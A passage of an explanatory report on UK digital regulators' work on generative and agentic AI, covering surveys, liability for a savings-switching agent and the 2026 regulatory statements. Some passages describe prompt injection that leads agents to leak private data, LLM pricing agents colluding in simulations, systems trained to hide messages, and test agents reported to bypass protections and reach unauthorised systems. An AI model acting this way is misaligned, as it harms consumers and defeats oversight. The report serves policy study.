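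Thinks followed up with an online survey of 4,000 people in January 2025, with quotas to match the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. The DRCF published the results that April. When asked directly, 35% said they had used generative AI. Another 40% said they had not, or were unsure, but their answers to further questions showed that they had: 15% had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Google Gemini, and 25% had seen AI-written summaries in search results. People who do not know they are using AI have no reason to check its output for the errors typical of AI.

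The survey found less trust in regulation. Only 29% of respondents were confident that the UK regulated generative AI well, and 32% thought nobody regulated it. 53% expected no compensation in an imaginary case where someone lost money on an investment after following AI advice. The questions may explain part of the difference, since the 2024 participants had considered services in a regulated industry, while much of the survey concerned generative AI in general. The false sense of security that the interviews had suggested was concentrated among the keenest users, the 18% whom Thinks called "Confident Embracers". Of these, 76% believed that regulation was working well and 54% that people could get compensation, while 13% never checked the AI's answers.

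The survey report is unreliable on how many users have had problems. Thinks wrote that 70% of users had noticed none, but it put a follow-up question about harm only to users who had experienced a problem, and that group was 1,433 of the 2,037 users (70%). A chart also shows only 24% choosing "none of these", so Thinks probably meant that 70% had noticed problems. Among people who had experienced problems, 11% reported harm to themselves or others, such as scams or mistakes at work. That would be about 8% of all users if 70% had experienced problems, but only about 3% if 30% had.

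The DRCF also misreported how many people used the technology. After its Responsible Generative AI Forum in March 2025, which about 200 people attended, it wrote that 70% of UK adults "claim to have used GenAI". The figure in the published survey was 35%, or 75% including the unwitting users. One of the speakers, the academic Michael Veale, discussed how a user harmed by an AI product may be unable to work out which company is responsible when several contributed to it, a problem that better notices alone would not solve.

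More recent FCA research suggests that people mainly use AI to summarise, explain and compare financial information, and are less willing to use it the more independently it acts. Even so, 13% of consumers said they would give AI real-time access to their banking data.

### The regulators' own use of generative AI

The four regulators also use generative AI in their own work, and over the year to June 2026 they compared their experience in six internal sessions. The DRCF (2026) reported that the CMA had built a tool that goes through websites as a shopper would, looking for breaches of consumer law such as drip pricing, where a seller adds compulsory charges during checkout. The tool helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others.

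The FCA tried using language models to find "sludge", design that obstructs customers, such as by making a subscription hard to cancel. The models simulated different customers and could run many checks quickly, but they sometimes misread web pages, and the FCA concluded that people still had to verify the results. The regulators also discussed retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model passages from approved documents before it answers and reduces invented answers without eliminating them.

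Several of the regulators test their tools against answers that staff have prepared, and pass or fail a model according to a set threshold. The DRCF's account includes neither the pass rates nor the number of false alerts from the CMA's tool. The number of investigations shows that the tool is useful for finding leads, but outsiders cannot tell how accurate it is. The regulators' main safeguard is human review, although they were sceptical of it in 2022.

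### The 2026 call for input on consumers and AI

On 3 June 2026 the forum opened a call for input on consumers' interests in generative AI and in agentic AI, which plans and carries out actions with little human direction. The DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) contained 28 questions in two parts. In the first part, which had a deadline of 3 July, the regulators asked which risks consumers would accept in return for the benefits. In the second, open until 2 September, they asked what tools could protect consumers, such as a right to opt out of AI or a version of the Consumer Duty for other industries. The regulators suggested that leaving individuals to manage the risks alone might not be efficient, because people may lack the interest or knowledge that consent forms and terms and conditions rely on.

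In its *Response to Call for Input* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology and communications companies, opposed most of the new measures the regulators had raised. It argued that companies with valuable brands already have a reason to be careful, and that standard disclosures would soon be out of date. It saw no clear need for trust marks and no general case for strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault. It rejected a general right to opt out because AI is already part of ordinary products such as spam filters and maps. It also thought extending the Consumer Duty could be disproportionate and slow innovation.

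CCIA's best evidence against more notices is the cookie banner, which many people dismiss without reading. Its argument about brands is weaker because customers can only punish a careless company if they can see that its AI caused the harm, and 40% of respondents to the DRCF's survey had not realised they were using AI. CCIA also cited a poll it had commissioned, in which 51% of respondents said it would be concerning if the UK regulated AI more than other countries did. In the DRCF's survey, about two-thirds wanted companies to introduce generative AI more slowly to minimise risks. Each question steered respondents towards a particular worry, so neither result shows how much regulation the public wants.

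On liability, CCIA argued that accountability should rest with whoever controls how a model is deployed and deals with the end user. In the earlier example, that is the bank, and the 2024 participants expected to take their complaints there too. But this arrangement would give the developer little reason to tell the bank about the model's faults. CCIA did not answer the question about what means of redress exist and whether consumers trust them.

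The charity Citizens Advice, which gives the public free advice on debt and other issues, responded to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, so it was answering different questions from CCIA. It reported that more people were using and trusting language models for financial advice, and that some of the answers lacked nuance or cited fictional cases. Its advisers were already having difficulty with clients who did not believe them. CCIA expects better models to reduce such errors, but Citizens Advice is concerned that inaccurate answers may undermine regulated advice in the meantime. Its evidence comes from people who sought help, so it cannot show how common the problem is among all users.

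The DRCF's consumer project was still under way in August 2026. The DRCF planned to discuss the subject with interested groups later that year, and said the responses might inform its next Responsible AI Forum, in 2027.

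## Horizon scanning and the 2026 publications on AI agents

The four regulators had been studying AI agents for at least eight months when the consumer project opened in June 2026. They did this through horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of technologies that regulators will have to deal with, which is the job of a joint Horizon Scanning and Emerging Technology team. The DRCF gathered views on where to focus before settling its projects for 2025–26. To study agents, the team read existing research, wrote scenarios of how the technology might develop and discussed them in workshops with specialists from the four regulators. This work mainly produces foresight papers, which explore coming technologies and do not set out policy. Earlier papers covered subjects including digital identity, quantum computing and the metaverse. The team's plans for 2026–27 cover new interfaces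 between people and digital services, consumer robots, and how several of these technologies together might change everyday life.

With AI agents, the regulators went from a request for views to a letter to ministers in 13 months.

### The call for views and the Thematic Innovation Hub

In October 2025 the DRCF launched its Thematic Innovation Hub, a programme of meetings and advice on one technology at a time, and chose agentic AI as the first theme. The Hub followed a pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which the DRCF said had improved innovators' understanding of digital regulation.

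The DRCF's *Call for Views*, open from 10 October to 6 November 2025, invited responses from developers, companies that deploy agents, lawyers, academics and civil society. Because the forum is not a legal entity, it treated each response as information submitted to all four regulators. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025), which represents 300 firms, told the regulators that agents could make financial services safer and more personal. The Hub also held a webinar and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

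The DRCF (2026) published eight takeaways from these discussions on 10 April. Firms said that agents act much faster than anyone can review their actions, and one proposed remedy was to release new capabilities in stages and monitor them as they run. Permission was another difficulty, because an agent may keep working long after the user's original request. An "intent expiry" would end the agent's authority once the task was done, for instance once the user had obtained a mortgage. Firms also asked regulators to base duties on how much autonomy a system has and where a company uses it, rather than on whether it is called "agentic".

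The DRCF drew these points from its engagement with firms. The three participants it quoted, from Salesforce, Skyscanner and compostable.ai, all praised the exercise. The takeaways therefore reflect what businesses wanted more than what their customers would accept.

### What counts as an agent

The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026. Like the 2022 papers, it carries a note warning readers not to take it as policy. It defines AI agents as increasingly autonomous services that can directly affect the world outside the software, and agentic AI as a system of such agents working together. A chatbot that looks up a train time is not an agent on this definition, because an agent would use the train time as one step in a longer task in which it makes a plan, acts on it, examines the result and continues. To do so it needs a way of planning, access to other software, and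 a memory of what it has already done. In a system that arranges holidays, a supervising agent might wait until another agent has booked the hotel before telling a third to book the flights.

The definition also covers agents that do not use language models, such as some recommendation systems. The regulators preferred a broad term, as they had with "algorithmic processing" in 2022. They added that they were not trying to agree a common definition for all four regulators.

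The paper describes five levels of autonomy, which a savings account can illustrate. A "tool" lists interest rates when the user asks. An "assistant" compares accounts and proposes a switch, but leaves the user to make it. An "operator" carries out the whole switch once the user authorises it, then reports back. A "collaborator" would monitor the market and begin switches itself, asking for approval when the stakes were high. An "autonomous actor" would manage the user's savings with little human help, perhaps with a spending limit and a kill switch. The regulators thought most products in use were assistants or operators, and called the top two levels largely theoretical.

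Their own evidence suggested that this could change quickly. GAIA tests general AI assistants on tasks that are simple for people but hard for machines. In the original study, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. By the time of the foresight paper, several of the best systems scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The regulators advised caution because developers can raise a system's score by running the same test repeatedly and adjusting the system to it. The increase is still large, and the paper's ranking of products reflects only the position in March 2026.

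### Four possible futures

The regulators adapted four scenarios from an earlier ICO report to explore what might happen next. The scenarios differ in how capable agents become and how widely people adopt them.

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Scarce simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere |
| **High capability** | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents |

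Specialists from the four regulators examined where the regulators' powers could reinforce one another in each scenario and where their requirements might conflict. The scenario in which agents are mediocre but popular deserves separate attention, because many people would rely on systems that often make mistakes. The regulators did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They arranged the paper's analysis by subject, such as governance or competition, so readers cannot tell which concerns apply to which scenario.

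### Benefits and risks

The main benefit for consumers would be help with "life admin". An agent could search for products, keep comparing prices after a purchase and deal with a tedious cancellation process. This could particularly help disabled people and those with limited English. In business, the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process claims for spoiled food.

Most of the measured gains come from less autonomous systems. A study of customer support staff found that a generative AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14–15%. In a government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 20,000 civil servants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The software did not replace the worker in either case. The figures support the claim that AI can speed up office work, but they provide little evidence about whether people would be better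 off letting an agent shop for them.

Many of the risks arise because an agent combines steps that a person would normally take separately, which the regulators call "action bundling". It might collect personal data, choose a product, accept the terms and pay within seconds, leaving the user no obvious moment to object. Asking for approval at every step would be safer only if people read the requests, and the paper warns of "consent fatigue", where users start to approve everything automatically. It suggests clear thresholds instead, such as requiring the agent to ask before making a payment.

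Users may also stop comparing products themselves. Companies would then compete to be chosen by the agent, and an agent that earned commission from some of them could steer users towards those companies without their knowledge. If the agent has stored years of a user's preferences, switching providers becomes difficult. Respondents to the call for views therefore considered it crucial that people can take their data to a new provider.

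Agents are also vulnerable to "prompt injection" attacks, in which a criminal hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Language models cannot reliably tell this text from their user's instructions, so the agent may follow it and, for example, send out private information. The same attack can work on a chatbot, but an agent with access to an inbox and a bank account can do more damage.

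The paper leaves out wider social and environmental effects because they fall outside the four regulators' remits. Respondents had objected to similar omissions in 2022.

### Collusion in simulated markets

In 2022 the regulators had only expert concern to cite about pricing systems that collude by themselves. By 2026 they could cite experiments.

In a hypothetical example, two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20 to supply, and each lets an agent set its price. Competition should push the price down towards £20. But if each agent learns that the other immediately matches any cut, neither has much to gain from cutting, and both may settle at £30 without exchanging a message.

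In the experiments that the DRCF reviewed, agents built on language models repeatedly reached prices above the competitive level and kept them there without being told to. Similar behaviour appeared in simulated auctions and financial markets, and some agents that controlled quantities instead of prices divided a market between them. The regulators pointed out that all these results come from simulations or other controlled experiments. The results show that agents can collude in this way, but not how often they would do so in a real market, where new competitors may enter and customers may switch.

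The regulators were more speculative about secret communication between agents. Researchers have trained AI systems to hide messages in ordinary text, but this does not show that agents would start doing so by themselves.

If agents behaved in real markets as they do in the experiments, the CMA could find it hard to respond. The UK's prohibition on cartels covers agreements and coordinated practices between firms, and software that only adapts to a rival's prices may involve neither. The DRCF advised businesses to be cautious about using agents to set prices, and said regulators might need new ways of detecting collusion.

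### An agent that switches a savings account

All four regulators say that existing law applies to agents. The foresight paper illustrates this with a retailer's customer assistant, but responsibility is a more pressing question for a switching agent because it deals with other companies on the user's behalf.

Suppose a technology company sells an agent that finds better savings rates. One user has £10,000 in an instant-access account paying 3% a year. The agent moves the money to a one-year account paying 4.5% without telling her that early withdrawal costs six months' interest. Six months later she needs the money and withdraws it, and the penalty takes all the interest she has earned. The old account would have paid her about £150.

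| Law and regulator | What it requires | What it means for the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection (ICO) | Organisations use only the personal data they need, explain how they use it and keep it secure | The agent may need her balance and savings goals, but probably not her whole inbox |
| Consumer law (CMA) | Businesses make accurate claims, offer fair terms and meet minimum standards of quality | The company must explain the agent's limits and cannot rely on unfair small print to avoid responsibility |
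| Competition law (CMA) | Firms do not collude or abuse a dominant position | A dominant company could break the law if its agent unfairly favoured its own accounts over rivals' |
| Financial regulation (FCA) | Firms obtain authorisation for regulated activities, and the Consumer Duty requires good outcomes for retail customers | The company may need authorisation to move her money |
| Online safety (Ofcom) | Search services assess and reduce the risk that users meet illegal content or content harmful to children | If the agent searches several websites it may count as a search service, and the company would have to consider fraudulent savings sites |

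The company that sold the agent is the most likely to be answerable for the lost £150. The DRCF holds that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation behind it. Respondents to the call for views mentioned a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's bad advice. The case does not bind UK courts, but its reasoning would be familiar to them.

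Other companies may share the blame. If the new bank's website misstated the penalty, the bank could be responsible. If the underlying model misread a correct page, its developer may be partly at fault, but the user probably has no contract with that developer. The regulators call this spread of responsibility the "many hands" problem, and respondents asked them to consider the duties of model developers. The user's claim would be weaker if the agent had clearly described the penalty and she had approved the switch.

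Her protection also depends on the company's status. If the FCA has authorised it, the Consumer Duty can apply to the service. If its activities fall outside financial regulation, she must rely mainly on consumer and data protection law. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is worried about agents blurring this boundary, especially when they start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

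If the agent switched her energy supplier instead, data protection and consumer law would apply in much the same way. The FCA would have a smaller role, and many of the specific rules would come from Ofgem, which is not a member of the forum.

The foresight paper overstates one legal requirement. It says human supervision is necessary whenever an agent uses personal data to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed that requirement for ordinary personal data. The ICO was still revising its guidance when the paper appeared.

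Law firms treated the paper as advice despite its disclaimer. In *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), Lewis Silkin told clients to give agents access to data on a need-to-know basis, as they would employees, and to define when an agent must defer to a person. Ashurst pointed out that companies operating in both the UK and the EU would have to plan for the UK's approach diverging further from the EU's AI Act.

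### From discussion to expectations

The regulators took a firmer line in October 2026. On 8 October the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The enquiries concerned reports that agents in tests had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached external systems (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Such behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view from only six months earlier that highly autonomous agents were largely theoretical. The ICO had not found anyone in breach of the law.

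The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agentic AI to inform guidance and a statutory code. It acknowledged that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. Existing law does cover agents, as the regulators say, but the ICO doubts that developers can easily comply with all of it.

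On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It concerns personal AI agents, which act for an individual, for example by buying, booking or paying. The regulators explained how existing law applies to these agents, listed the work each regulator was doing, and agreed to keep collaborating as more people used the agents.

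On 16 November the regulators wrote jointly to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI. The letter, which the DRCF (2026) published the same day, reported on this work and set out what they expected of companies bringing personal agents to the UK. They wanted companies to approach them "early and openly". Some had done so, but the regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

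The foresight paper had invited debate about what agents might become. In the statement and the letter, the regulators took a common position on products about to go on sale and told ministers that some companies were falling short. Neither document creates a new legal duty, and the forum cannot enforce them. According to Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, it has no power even to break a deadlock between its members. A company that ignores the letter still faces the individual regulators' powers.

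### The launch of Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had told it about the plan several weeks earlier and had since changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA did not say which terms had changed. It was still in discussions with Meta and intended to examine how Muse worked in practice.

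The statement is more specific than the foresight paper about what consumer law requires. A supplier must explain the agent's risks when a user signs up, and again when the user makes choices that affect those risks. The user must be able to control easily what the agent can access and how far it can act alone. The terms must match the marketing and must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the savings example, a company that advertised an agent as able to "take care of your money" would struggle to defend a clause that made the customer bear the cost of the agent's mistakes.

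The CMA and the ICO also issued joint advice to consumers, suggesting among other things that they start with an agent's most limited mode. The four regulators set up a single online form for reporting problems with Muse or other agents. In 2022, respondents had asked for a single route for complaints about algorithms. The form partly meets that request, although the CMA presented it as a way to share experiences, not to get money back.

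The FCA published its own expectations the same day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The expectations are addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so they reach companies that may not think of themselves as offering financial services. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has also given examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

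Loosemore, a former deputy director of the Government Digital Service, welcomed the regulators' letter but criticised the government for having no equivalent position on agents that use public services. He argued that rules developed for shopping should not simply carry over to these services, where mistakes can have much more serious consequences. For example, an agent that enters the wrong income on a benefits claim could leave its user without money for rent. The ICO oversees how public bodies use personal data, but no member of the forum can decide whether a government department should accept claims from agents.
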